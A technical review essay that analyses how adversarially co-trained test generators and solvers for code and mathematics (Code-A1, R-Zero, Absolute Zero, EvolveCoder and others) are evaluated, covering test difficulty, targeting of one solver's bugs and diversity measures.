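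The solver stayed fixed during round two, so the rise in reward within that round reflects a change in the generator, which learned to detect faulty programs it had been missing. Its individual tests didn't necessarily become harder, because the reward applies to the whole set and the generator also earns reward for writing valid tests. If the tests detect faults independently, 26% more valid tests per problem, such as an increase from seven to about nine, would be enough to raise the reward from 0.375 to 0.447.

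The larger gain in round two, 0.07 compared with 0.02 in round one, may be due to changes in training rather than the stronger solver. Lee and colleagues trained the generator for more than three times as many steps in round two and used a learning rate five times higher. A fair comparison would train the round-one generator against the original solver with round two's step count and learning rate.

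In the matrix, UTRL's results cover the old generator against both solvers and the new generator against the new solver, but not the new generator against the old solver. With this order of replacement, the results can't distinguish progress from cycling. If the round-two tests detected more of the original solver's programs than the round-one tests did, that would be good evidence that they were harder in general.

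*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the reverse case, in which the questions change while the solver stays fixed. Its question writer trains for five steps, and then its solver trains for ten steps on the new questions. The solver's reward drops sharply each time new questions arrive, which the paper attributes to harder questions. That is plausible, but any unfamiliar questions might lower the reward, because the solver has just spent ten steps practising on the previous batch. Testing the solver on a fresh batch from the previous version of the question writer would help separate the two effects, since an equally large drop there would suggest that the newer version's questions were unfamiliar but not harder.

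### Programs from other models

Lee and colleagues compared the round-one and round-two generators by using their tests to choose among programs from models outside the training loop. For each of 945 problems, a model wrote 32 programs. They selected the one that passed the most generated tests, then used the benchmark's own tests to determine whether it was correct. Better tests should lead to a correct program being chosen more often. They didn't measure failure rates.

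| Model that wrote the programs | Correct choices with round-one tests | Correct choices with round-two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.7% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.6% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o | 15.9% | 16.7% |

The improvement appears for all four models, including GPT-4o, which comes from another company, so the generator probably learned more than the quirks of the solver it trained against. However, the gains are small, about 5 to 13 problems out of 945. The smallest is for the original Qwen3-4B, the paper's closest match to the missing cell of the matrix. The gains could also come from fewer wrong tests rather than harder ones, because a wrong test can reject a correct program.

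Test fidelity, another measure, shows whether the tests fail the right programs. For each problem, Lee and colleagues collected 128 programs, 32 from each of the same four models. They scored every program with both the generated tests and the benchmark's tests, which average about 200 per problem. Fidelity is the Spearman correlation between the two lists of scores. It is 1 if both sets of tests rank the programs in the same order and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

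Training raised the fidelity of Qwen3-4B's tests from 0.528 to 0.794, although one passage in the paper gives 0.741 for the trained model. Tests from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model at the time, scored 0.800. The fidelity of the larger Qwen3-14B's tests rose from 0.641 to 0.827 after one round of generator training.

Fidelity is useful alongside difficulty because equally difficult tests can differ in fidelity. Tests that fail a random half of all programs have a difficulty of 0.5 and a fidelity near zero, while tests that fail exactly the worse half have the same difficulty but high fidelity. Fidelity can also rise without the tests getting harder, since removing invalid tests can improve the ranking. The reported figures compare the models before and after training, so they don't show whether fidelity kept rising from one round to the next.

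### Absolute Zero's questions over time

Chae and colleagues measured how the difficulty of Absolute Zero's coding puzzles changed during training. They collected 800 questions from different stages, all of which required working out a program's output from its code and input. Two fixed models with seven billion parameters answered each question eight times. One had been trained with Absolute Zero, and the other was the same model before that training.

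The solve rates fell for questions from later in training. Since both solvers were fixed, the questions must have changed. The untrained model's results are especially useful because it never practised on these questions, so it had no advantage on the early ones. Wrong answer keys are unlikely to explain the drop, because Absolute Zero gets its answers by running the programs. This is fairly direct evidence that the puzzle writer's questions became harder for a fixed solver, at least for this type of question. The two solvers are closely related, though, and a model from another family might have found different questions difficult.

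Harder questions aren't necessarily more useful for training. Chae and colleagues tried a 50% target in Absolute Zero, and it lowered final validation accuracy by 2%. They concluded that the gains of R-Zero, which has a similar reward, probably come from other parts of that system. A drop this small in one experiment is weak evidence that the target does harm, but it doesn't support the idea that aiming for medium difficulty is enough.

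### A real matrix from R-Zero

Huang and colleagues published a cross-play matrix for R-Zero, whose question writer and solver work on mathematics. They took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and tested the untrained model and three saved solvers on them, using GPT-4o's answers as the key. The figures are the share of answers that were correct, so harder questions have lower numbers:

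| Questions from | Untrained model | Solver at step 15 | Solver at step 30 | Solver at step 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | 48.0% | 59.0% | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| Round two | 52.5% | 53.0% | 51.5% | 53.5% |
| Round three | 44.0% | 47.0% | 45.0% | 50.5% |

The solver at step 15 answered 59% of the round-one questions correctly but only 47% of the round-three questions, which was cited as direct evidence that the questions were getting harder. With 200 questions per round, the standard error of the difference between two rounds is about 5 percentage points, so a 12-point drop is probably not just chance.

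However, the solver at step 15 had trained on questions from round one, as had the later solvers, which continued from it. Their high scores on the first row may partly reflect practice on that kind of question, and their accuracy could then fall on later questions because those were less familiar. The untrained model is the only neutral reference in the table. Its accuracy rose by 4.5 points and then fell to 4 points below where it started, but both differences could be due to chance. The matrix is therefore much weaker evidence of rising difficulty than it appears from the step-15 column.

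The questions had already passed through R-Zero's filter, which keeps those on which the current solver's answers partly disagree, so the filter may account for part of any rise in difficulty. The answer key also came from a model that could be wrong, perhaps more often on harder questions.

### Harder questions from harder examples

A larger rise appears in the results of Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *D²Evo*, a system that also trains a question writer and a solver on mathematics. They had the untrained model attempt each generated question 32 times and defined difficulty as the percentage of attempts that failed:

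| Version of the question writer | Difficulty for untrained Qwen3-4B | Difficulty for untrained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Round one | 58.1 | 45.7 |
| Round two | 70.7 | 64.4 |
| Round three | 73.9 | 70.7 |

Each column is for a separate training run that started from that model. The answers attached to the questions also became more reliable. In the Qwen3-4B run, their agreement with GPT-5.2's answers rose from 64.5% to 76.5%, so the rise in difficulty probably didn't come mainly from wrong answer keys. When Zhang and colleagues ran R-Zero for comparison, its questions were easier and their difficulty soon levelled off, which fits the unclear trend in R-Zero's own matrix.

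But a selection rule that people wrote was at least partly responsible for this rise. Before each round, the system searches a fixed collection of real problems for those that the current solver gets right between 40% and 80% of the time, and the question writer trains with these as examples. As the solver improves, the chosen examples get harder, which Zhang and colleagues give as the reason for the rising difficulty. The questions did get harder for a fixed solver, but this is not a clear case of a curriculum emerging from competition alone.

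The rule also seems to affect the final result. When Zhang and colleagues chose the examples at random instead, average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell from 51.35% to 49.22% for the 4B model and from 55.32% to 53.11% for the 8B model.

### Harder, or just longer, odder or wrong

Even a rise in difficulty for a neutral reference solver can have uninteresting causes, and length is probably the most common. A model that traces each step of a program correctly 99% of the time will get a 10-step program right about 90% of the time and a 50-step program right about 61% of the time, although no step in the longer program is harder. Chae and colleagues found that Absolute Zero's later questions drew longer answers. This could mean that the questions needed more thought or only that the programs took longer to trace. Comparing early and late questions with the same number of steps would help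 separate these explanations.

In code testing, a very large input can make a correct program fail by pushing it past the time limit. UTRL, for example, counts a program as failing if it takes more than 10 seconds, even if it would eventually return the right answer. In programming competitions this is often a legitimate failure, because speed is part of the task. But counting timeouts separately from wrong outputs is useful, because a generator that learns to write ever larger inputs is exploiting only one weakness.

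Size is especially misleading when the reward favours it. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, trained a single model to write and solve optimisation problems, such as dividing a limited budget between projects. As evidence of progress, they give sample problems from different points in training:

| Round of training | Variables | Constraints |
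|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 9 | 8 | 13 |
| 14 | 9 | 10 |

The problem writer's reward depends partly on the number of variables and constraints. The targets start at five of each, and the system adjusts them after each round to match the problems that are moderately difficult for the solver. So the growth in size is partly a result of the reward. Nearly all of the growth in these samples happens by round 4, and the number of constraints falls after that.

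Jiang and colleagues also measured solve rates, but they tested each problem only on the solver from the same round and pooled the results from all 15 rounds. The pooled figures show how well the problems suited the solver on average, but they can't show whether the problems got harder over time. Running the saved problems on the untrained model would answer that much more clearly.

Obscure tests are harder to recognise. For the second-largest-number problem, a generator might learn to put an extra blank line between the numbers because many programs crash on it. If the problem allows the blank line, the test is valid and difficult, but it has little to do with finding the second-largest number. One check is to run the tests on solvers of clearly different ability. If stronger solvers pass much more often, the tests probably measure skill at the task. If strong and weak solvers fail about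 equally often, the cause may be an oddity of the input format. Test fidelity is based on a similar comparison between individual programs.

Mislabelled tests can make a generator's tests seem harder even when the valid ones haven't changed. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) found that the share of valid questions in R-Zero fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Suppose that in every round a fixed solver matches the answer key on 70% of the valid questions and 10% of the invalid ones. Its measured solve rate would fall from about 56% to 34%, even though the valid questions were no harder.

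## How tests become targeted at one solver's mistakes

A generator's valid tests can get harder for a fixed solver without the generator learning anything about the solver it trained against. Wang and colleagues claim that the generator in *Code-A1* does learn to exploit flaws in the particular program it reads. Checking this requires separating tests that are hard for most programs from tests that exploit a flaw in one program.

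### Hard tests and targeted tests

For the second-largest-number problem, the test [7, 7, 4] defeats only the faulty sorting program, because that program keeps duplicates. The test [−5, −2, −9] defeats only the faulty scanning program, which mishandles negative numbers. A list of ten million numbers might defeat both programs by making them exceed the time limit. It would then be harder than either short list for this pair of programs, but not targeted at either of them.

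On Codeforces, a competitive programming site, contestants can read each other's programs and try to "hack" them by submitting an input that reveals a flaw. *CodeHacker* describes an automated agent that imitates this practice. One of its methods, the anti-hash attack, targets programs that store items in a hash table, which uses a formula to determine where each item goes. The attack picks items that the formula sends to the same place, which can make the program extremely slow. This test is highly targeted because a program with a different formula would usually handle the same input without slowing down as much.

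A test can also be both hard and targeted. If most solvers' programs mishandle duplicates, the input [7, 7, 4] makes most of them fail and fits the specific flaw in each. So when a program fails a test that a generator wrote for it, the failure alone doesn't show that the generator used the program to write the test.

### A measure of targeting

One simple measure is the failure rate on the target program, meaning the program that the generator read when it wrote the tests, minus the failure rate on other programs of similar ability. Write *F*(*i*, *j*) for the share of tests written with program *i* as the target that program *j* fails. For a group of programs that attempt the same problem, the targeting score is

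average of *F*(*i*, *i*) − average of *F*(*i*, *j*) for *i* ≠ *j*

Every program has to be the target in turn, because some programs are worse than others. A program that fails 80% of tests, whichever program the generator targets, raises both averages equally and so doesn't affect the difference between them.

If the generator writes [7, 7, 4] for the sorting program and [−5, −2, −9] for the scanning program, the score is 1 − 0 = 1. If it writes the ten-million-number list for both, and both fail, the score is 1 − 1 = 0.

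The meaning of the score depends on where the other programs come from. In the earlier example, six of the solver's eight programs had the same flaw with duplicates. A test written for one of the six would also defeat the other five, so comparing the solver's programs with each other would give a low score even if the generator had used its target's code to write the test. This comparison mostly detects adaptation to differences between individual programs. The other programs should come from a different solver with a similar solve rate if the goal is to find out whether the generator has learned the solver's recurring mistakes. A black-box generator could score well on this second comparison because it can learn those mistakes through its reward, but it can't adapt to an individual program.

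Wang and colleagues did not report either comparison, although their system produces most of what is needed for the first. Each of the solver's eight programs already runs on its own 40 new tests. Running all 320 tests on all eight programs would take 2,560 runs per problem, which seems feasible for a few saved copies of the models.

### The Code-A1 experiment

Wang and colleagues started the generator and the solver from the same copy of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for programming, and repeated the experiment at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained on 9,688 hard problems from KodCode, a synthetic collection of programming exercises. Training took 111 steps of 256 problems each, so the models saw each problem about three times.

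Before the adversarial training, the generator was given faulty programs and trained to reproduce the existing tests for the same problems, which taught it the test format.

During adversarial training, the researchers prompt the generator to look for places where the program's logic is too simple for the problem, and to write inputs that hit these "blind spots". The prompt recommends boundary values and rare branches over simple inputs. These instructions make it harder to say that the targeting emerged from competition. But if the generator had the same instructions at the start of training, they alone can't explain a change that happened later.

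### Tracing the threeSum example

The main evidence for targeting comes from the threeSum problem, where a program must find the distinct triplets that add up to a given target. Wang and colleagues published one of the solver's early programs, eight tests the generator wrote before training, and eight it wrote after.

The program sorts the list and takes each number in turn as the first of a triplet, skipping repeats. It then searches the rest of the list with two pointers, one at each end. If the three numbers add up to less than the target, it moves the left pointer to the right, and if they add up to more, it moves the right pointer to the left. When they equal the target, it records the triplet and moves both pointers inwards by one place, but it doesn't skip neighbours equal to the numbers it has just used, as a correct program would.

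The input [0, 0, 0, 0] with a target sum of 0 does not expose the flaw. The program takes the first zero and places its pointers on the second and fourth. After it records the triplet, both pointers move to the third zero, and the search ends because they have met. The program correctly returns one triplet.

On [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1], the program takes −2 and places its pointers on the first and last 1. It records [−2, 1, 1], then moves the pointers to the two middle 1s and returns the same triplet a second time, although the problem forbids duplicates.

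More generally, the program repeats a triplet only if the list after the triplet's first number has at least two copies of each of the other two numbers, or four if those two are equal. Four zeros therefore do not expose the flaw, but five would have.

None of the eight tests generated before training meets this condition. Four of them also appear among the problem's existing tests, which don't expose the flaw either. After training, six of the eight tests expose it. The exceptions are [0, 0, 0, 0] and [−100, 50, 50, 50], which has one 50 too few.

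So the generator did get much better at defeating this program, and the expected outputs of all eight later tests are correct. To see how specific the improvement is, the same tests can be traced on another program with a different flaw. The reference solution has a line that skips a repeated first number. Deleting that line gives an altered program that handles equal neighbours correctly but may find the same triplet again from a second copy of its first number. Traced by hand, the later tests give these results:

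| Test from after training (target sum 0) | Published program | Altered program |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0, 0, 0] | Passes | Fails |
| [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1] | Fails | Passes |
| [−2, 0, 0, 2, 2] | Fails | Passes |
| [−1, −1, −1, 2, 2] | Fails | Fails |
| [−4, 2, 2, 2, 2] | Fails | Passes |
| [−6, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3] | Fails | Passes |
| [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 2] | Fails | Passes |
| [−100, 50, 50, 50] | Passes | Passes |

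On the tests from before training, the published program fails none and the altered program fails three, including [−1, −1, 0, 1]. On the tests from after training, the published program fails six and the altered program fails two. The published program's failure rate minus the altered program's therefore rose from −37.5 to +50 percentage points. The altered program does slightly better on the later tests, so they did not become harder for every program.

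This result is more favourable to Wang and colleagues' claim than the heavy repetition in the later lists. But it covers only half of the targeting score, because the generator was never given the altered program as its target. If it read that program and wrote lists such as [−1, −1, 0, 1], it would be adapting its tests to the program. If it wrote the same eight tests again, the average failure rate would be 50% on both the targets and the other programs, so the targeting score would be zero. It would then have learned a good general recipe for threeSum, perhaps because many of the solver's programs had this flaw during training.

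It is also only one example, which the researchers presumably chose because it shows a clear change. Repeating the exercise on a few hundred randomly chosen problems would be much more convincing.

### What the solver gains when the generator sees its program

Wang and colleagues also trained a version of the 1.5-billion-parameter system in which the generator could not see the solver's program. The table compares the resulting solvers on three sets of programming problems. In the self-play system, a separate baseline, one model writes both the programs and the tests, and it also writes the tests without seeing the programs.

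| Solver's training | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.42% | 60.87% | 29.34% |
| Code-A1 without sight of the program | 68.66% | 62.99% | 33.34% |
| Self-play | 70.64% | 63.54% | 33.47% |
| Full Code-A1 | 72.69% | 63.33% | 34.82% |

Hiding the program lowered the HumanEval+ score from 72.69% to 68.66%, a larger drop on that benchmark than removing either of the other two components caused. Wang and colleagues present this as a direct demonstration of the value of white-box access. Scores on the other two benchmarks fell by 0.34 and 1.48 points. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so the four-point drop amounts to about seven problems. Repeated training runs would help show how much of it is chance.

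The self-play result is a bigger problem for this interpretation. Self-play also hides the program from the test writer, yet on all three benchmarks it beat the version of Code-A1 that does the same, and on MBPP+ it also beat the full system. So the loss of targeted tests probably doesn't explain all of the four-point drop.

One possible cause is noise in the solver's rewards, because Code-A1 gives each program its own tests while self-play uses the same tests for all of them. If the version that couldn't see the program still gave each one its own tests, it had this noise without the benefit of tailored tests. The full system's lead over self-play, about two points on HumanEval+, may be a fairer estimate of what white-box generation adds, although the two systems also differ in other ways.

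Access to the program might also help the generator in ways unrelated to the program's flaws. For example, the program shows how the function handles its inputs, which could make valid tests easier to write. On a separate test-writing benchmark, 27.05% of the full system's tests were valid, compared with 23.77% for the version trained without access to the program.

A useful control would show the generator a different model's program for the same problem, but run the tests on the solver's own program. The generator would still see working code in the right format, but not the solver's specific mistakes. If the solver learned just as much, targeting would not be the reason white-box generation helps.

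### Checking for learned habits

Another result from the same paper says something about whether the generator learned its solver's habits. Wang and colleagues had the 3-billion-parameter solver write 16 programs per problem and the generator write 16 sets of tests without seeing them. They then selected the program that passed the most tests. The figures are average scores over the three benchmarks:

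| Programs from | Selected with the untrained generator's tests | Selected with the trained generator's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained solver | 65.13% | 65.82% |
| Trained solver | 67.45% | 67.81% |

Adversarial training made the generator's tests slightly more useful for both solvers, with a gain of 0.69 points on the untrained solver's programs and 0.36 points on the trained solver's. This is the opposite of the pattern we might expect if the generator had learned the habits of the solver it trained with.

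These differences are too small to settle the question. The comparison is also slightly biased against the generator, because a successful solver will have stopped making many of the mistakes its generator learned to exploit. A better comparison would use a solver saved shortly before the end of training and programs from an unrelated model with a similar solve rate.

### Validity rose more reliably than fault detection

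Wang and colleagues also measured the generator's tests on part of UnLeakedTestBench, a benchmark for writing tests. They compared it with the original model, a model that had only the imitation training, and the self-play model. The mutation score in this table is for five tests, and the combined score is the product of the other two columns:

| Size | Generator's training | Valid tests | Mutation score | Combined score |
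|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 16.29% | 22.30% | 3.63 |
| 1.5B | Imitation | 14.76% | 29.45% | 4.35 |
| 1.5B | Self-play | 23.39% | 28.91% | 6.76 |
| 1.5B | Code-A1 | 27.05% | 26.41% | 7.14 |
| 3B | None | 20.93% | 42.55% | 8.91 |
| 3B | Imitation | 23.51% | 36.29% | 8.53 |
| 3B | Self-play | 29.64% | 50.92% | 15.09 |
| 3B | Code-A1 | 30.86% | 49.56% | 15.29 |
| 7B | None | 28.73% | 51.25% | 14.72 |
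| 7B | Imitation | 28.72% | 50.85% | 14.60 |
| 7B | Self-play | 35.13% | 55.57% | 19.52 |
| 7B | Code-A1 | 37.15% | 53.14% | 19.74 |

Code-A1 has the best combined score at every size, but only because more of its tests are valid. Its mutation score is lower than that of self-play at all three sizes, and at 1.5B parameters it is also lower than that of the model with only imitation training. The paper emphasises that the trained 3B model beats the untrained 7B model on the combined score. This result also depends on validity, because the 3B model's mutation score is slightly lower (49.56% compared with 51.25%).

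Code-A1 compares better with self-play when one test is used instead of five. Its mutation score is higher than self-play's at 1.5 billion parameters (17.31% vs. 14.82%) and 7 billion (35.50% vs. 31.42%), though still lower at 3 billion. The training prompt may have encouraged this, since it included a warning to the generator that only the first few tests would count.

These mutation scores are weak evidence about targeting, because planted faults may not resemble the solver's own mistakes. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) rejected mutation testing in favor of real mistakes from language models, because small artificial edits can differ from those mistakes in both form and meaning. A generator could therefore get a lower mutation score even as it became better at exploiting one solver's habits.

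### Language models often fail to use the program they read

The case for white-box generation depends on a model being able to read a faulty program, work out what is wrong and write an input that exposes it. Several studies of models without adversarial training suggest that this is difficult.

Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, collected 500 Codeforces problems and 100,000 faulty programs that people had submitted for them. They gave models two tasks. In the fault coverage task, the model saw only the problem, and its score was the share of all the faulty programs that its tests detected. In the fault exposure task, the model also read one faulty program and had to write a single input to defeat it. The table shows the results for one test:

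| Test writer | Faulty programs detected without reading any of them | Target program detected after reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 56.2% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 36.7% | 33.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 31.9% | 41.6% |

The human experts seem to have gained a great deal from reading the program, but 16 of the 19 models scored lower on the fault exposure task, in which they could read it. That task used a selected sample of the faulty programs, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable, and the human figures come from only two experts on 20 problems. Still, if the models had used the programs as well as the experts did, they should have had a large advantage on this task.

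These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable. The results are still relevant to *Code-A1*, whose largest generator started from a model of the same family and size as the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in the table. Before training, that generator probably made little use of the program, so it could learn a lot from training.

Targeting also got harder as the flaws became subtler. Yang and colleagues graded the difficulty of each faulty program by how far it got through the official tests before failing. Qwen3-32B wrote tests that broke 52.7% of the easy programs but only 33.2% of the hard ones, while the human experts' rate fell only from 95.0% to 91.8%. As a solver improves during training, its flaws may therefore become harder for the generator to find by reading the code.

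The study by Huang, Zhang and colleagues allows a closer approximation of the targeting score. They had 11 older models write tests from a task description alone, or from the description plus a faulty program. They then ran the valid tests on that faulty program and on a separate set of faulty programs for the same tasks. These are the shares of faulty programs detected on HumanEval tasks for four of the models:

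| Model | What it read | Target program | Separate set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Description only | 95.3% | 57.6% | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Description and target | 88.2% | 55.3% | 32.9 |
| StarCoder2-7B | Description only | 80.0% | 51.8% | 28.2 |
| StarCoder2-7B | Description and target | 74.1% | 47.1% | 27.0 |
| Codestral-22B | Description only | 91.8% | 51.8% | 40.0 |
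| Codestral-22B | Description and target | 92.9% | 52.9% | 40.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Description only | 89.4% | 50.6% | 38.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Description and target | 60.0% | 36.5% | 23.5 |

The gaps are large even when the model had not read the target program, so they can't be evidence of targeting. The target programs were easier to defeat than the separate set, which is why the targeting score has to let programs swap roles. If reading the program had produced targeted tests, the gap would have grown between the two rows for each model, but it stayed the same or shrank.

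This is partly because a faulty program also misleads the model about the correct answer. On average across all 11 models, 78.3% of the tests for HumanEval tasks were correct when the models read only the task description, and 57.1% were correct when they also read a faulty program.

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) reports a similar problem with a newer model, GPT-4.1-nano. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a faulty program and marked the lines that existing tests didn't reach. Its new tests detected only 18.2% of the faults on HumanEval and 23.5% on LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, although they triggered roughly three times as many. The study explains that the model targeted the program's actual behaviour. It often found an input that made the program go wrong, then gave the wrong output as the expected one.

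*Code-A1* avoids much of this problem during training because it corrects wrong outputs, so the generator can still learn which inputs expose a flaw. This may explain why reading programs could help in *Code-A1* even though it hurt in the study by Huang, Zhang and colleagues.

### Rewards for defeating other programs too

A reward could encourage targeting directly by subtracting a test's success against other programs from its success against the target. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) describes a reward that does almost the opposite. Its test writer, called the Auditor, reads a program that another model has tried to repair. The Auditor gets no reward for an invalid test. For a valid test, it gets a reward if the test defeats the program it read, and more if the test also defeats other incorrect repairs.

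The researchers added the second part because most tests don't trigger rare bugs, so a reward based only on the target gave the Auditor little to learn from. This is sensible, but it favours tests that defeat many programs over tests that defeat just one. Targeting isn't always desirable, though. If [7, 7, 4] defeats the target and five other programs, it's probably a better training test than an input that exploits an oddity found only in the target.

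The same system already collects most of the information needed for a targeting score, since it runs the Auditor's tests on both the target and other programs. But the other programs are all incorrect. A fair comparison would also include programs of similar ability that are correct on this problem, since these should pass a targeted test.

### Adapting tests without training the generator

*EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted tests to the behaviour of programs without training a test generator. For each problem, eight open models wrote eight programs each. The researchers ran all 64 on the current tests, then gave some of the programs and their results to a language model that wrote new tests.

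In the adversarial step, the language model read the two most successful programs and three programs whose results differed as much as possible. It then had to write 20 tests likely to defeat at least one of the best programs. In the discriminative step, the model read five programs with similar or identical results and had to write tests that at least one of them passed and at least one failed.

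The discriminative step comes close to the definition of targeting because it looks for tests that separate programs of apparently equal ability. For example, if the sorting program and the scanning program had the same results so far, [7, 7, 4] would be a good test to add. More of the tests from this step than from the adversarial step passed the researchers' filters.

After three rounds, the average share of programs that passed all of a problem's tests fell from 43.80% to 31.22%. The pool of programs stayed fixed, but the average number of tests per problem rose from about 11 to 35, which could lower the share even if no single test was harder. The set of problems also changed slightly, because more of them met the researchers' requirements in later rounds.

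The pool also included the programs whose results had guided the new tests. Testing programs from a ninth model would show how much of the fall is specific to the pool.

Ruan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B separately on the tests from each round:

| Training tests | Average tests per problem | Average score on coding benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.8 |
| Initial tests | 10.76 | 46.6 |
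| Round one | 20.87 | 47.2 |
| Round two | 28.39 | 48.5 |
| Round three | 35.04 | 49.0 |

Training with the later tests gave a score 2.4 points higher than training with the initial ones. It's unclear how much of this gain came from adapting the tests to the programs, since adding 24 ordinary tests per problem might also have helped. Qwen3-4B was also one of the eight models in the pool, so some of the new tests were made in response to its mistakes. Rebuilding the tests without Qwen3-4B's eight programs would show whether that made a difference.

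*EvolveCoder* produces adapted tests from a prompt and a table of results, which makes it a useful comparison for *Code-A1*. A trained generator would have to do better than this to justify its adversarial training, at least for targeting.

Ruan and colleagues removed tests that fewer than 10% of the programs passed, because such tests were likely to be wrong. This filter also removes correct tests that expose a mistake nearly all the programs make. When exactly the same programs passed several of a problem's tests, another filter kept at most five of those tests, because tests aimed at one flaw can easily repeat each other. For example, the threeSum test [−4, 2, 2, 2, 2] is [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1] with every number doubled.

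## How to measure whether the tests stay varied

Once a generator finds one reliable way to defeat the solver, it can keep earning reward by repeating that method with different numbers. In the extreme form, called mode collapse, a model's outputs shrink to a few types, even though other types would earn just as much. The solver then keeps practising one fix while its other flaws remain.

A generator's tests can vary within one suite, across problems, or over the course of training, and one kind of variety can occur without the others. Suppose a generator writes the same five tests for every list problem: an empty list, a single number, repeated numbers, negative numbers and a very long list. Each suite is varied, but the suites for different problems are almost identical. Another generator might test only repeated numbers for one problem and only negative numbers for the next. Each of its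 suites is narrow, but together they are more varied. If it swapped the two kinds of test between problems every few hundred training steps, its tests would keep changing without including anything new.

Rewards and checks often protect only one of these kinds of variety. In Code-A1, Wang and colleagues discard a test that exactly repeats another in the same suite, but they don't compare suites from different problems or different points in training. Their reward even favours repetition within a suite, because it depends on the share of tests that the program fails. If a program has a single flaw and no stored tests, five variations on the test that exposes the flaw earn the full adversarial reward of 1, while one such test and four tests of other behaviour earn 0.2. Both suites earn the same under Lee and colleagues' reward.

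### Measures based on text and probability

The simplest measure is to count distinct strings, but this treats [7, 7, 4] and [8, 8, 5] as two different tests even though both check the same thing. BLEU, a score from machine translation, is more flexible because it measures how many short runs of words two texts share. Self-BLEU averages this score over a collection, so a high value means the wording is repetitive, but it still misses tests that check the same thing in different words.

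An embedding model turns a text into a vector, ideally so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Researchers can then use the distance between vectors to compare the meanings of two questions, even if the questions share few words. But the distance depends on what the embedding model learned to treat as similar. When the tests are short lists of numbers, there is little reason to expect the distance to track which bugs they expose.

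The Vendi score converts pairwise similarities into an effective number of different items. For *n* items, the score is exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the *n* by *n* table of similarities with every entry divided by *n*. Four unrelated tests score 4, and four identical ones score 1. If three are identical and the fourth is unrelated, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is 1.75. Any mistake in the similarities carries over into the score.

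Policy entropy measures how widely the generator spreads probability across possible next tokens. Chae and colleagues found that it fell during Absolute Zero's training, though it stayed higher for writing puzzles than for solving them. Entropy can be high because of variation in names and phrasing, which adds nothing to the tests, and a generator with low entropy can still write a different, well-chosen test for every problem.

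These measures can give conflicting results for the same training run. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds with three repeats in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*. The question writer's Vendi score and policy entropy had settled by the second round, as it kept recycling similar questions. Self-BLEU and the novelty rate (the share of questions more than a set embedding distance from every question in earlier rounds) stayed flat throughout, so anyone tracking only those two would have missed the collapse. The researchers also tried two methods designed to preserve policy entropy, but these left the structure of the questions, such as their length and the range of numbers in them, within 2% of ordinary R-Zero's.

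Another measure for programs is code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. It is closer to the purpose of testing than any comparison of texts, but a test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault. In the threeSum problem, one test the generator wrote before training, [−1, 0, 1, 2, −1, −4], runs every line of the solver's faulty program and takes both branches of every condition. The program still passes, and the later tests that expose the flaw do not increase coverage.

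### Which faulty programs each test detects

A more direct approach is to run the tests on a collection of faulty programs and compare the results. For the second-largest-number problem, the collection could include the sorting program that keeps duplicates, the scanning program that starts from zero, and a new program that removes duplicates and sorts but returns the second-smallest number.

| Test | Correct answer | Keeps duplicates | Starts from zero | Counts from the wrong end |
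|---|---|---|---|---|
| [7, 7, 4, 1] | 4 | **Fails** | Passes | Passes |
| [100, 3, 50, 100] | 50 | **Fails** | Passes | Passes |
| [2, 9, 9, 9, 5] | 5 | **Fails** | Passes | Passes |
| [1000000, 8, 1000000, 64] | 64 | **Fails** | Passes | Passes |
| [7, 7, 4] | 4 | **Fails** | Passes | **Fails** |
| [−5, −2, −9] | −5 | Passes | **Fails** | Passes |

The top four tests look quite different from each other, but they all detect the same single fault. The two short tests at the bottom together detect all three faults. If we calculate the Vendi score from which faults each test detects instead of from its text, the top four tests score 1 and the bottom two score 2.

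Tests with similar text can also differ in which bugs they catch. [7, 7, 4, 1] and [7, 7, 4] differ by a single number, but only the shorter list catches the program that counts from the wrong end. The longer list has three distinct values, so its second-smallest value is also its second-largest, and the program returns the right answer by luck.

In *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) used tables like this to build TC-Bench, a benchmark for test writers. They recorded each failure as 1 and each pass as 0, then calculated the table's rank, the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. They treated this as the number of independent error patterns and kept that many wrong programs per problem, choosing ones whose failures overlapped as little as possible. This left 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems, less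 than 2% of the submissions they started with.

The selection makes a large difference because most wrong programs repeat a few common mistakes. On 100 problems, the tests from one method detected almost all the wrong programs in the full collection but only a little over half of those in TC-Bench. Some of that gap is probably because Luo and colleagues also removed programs that were easy to catch because they failed more than 80% of the official tests.

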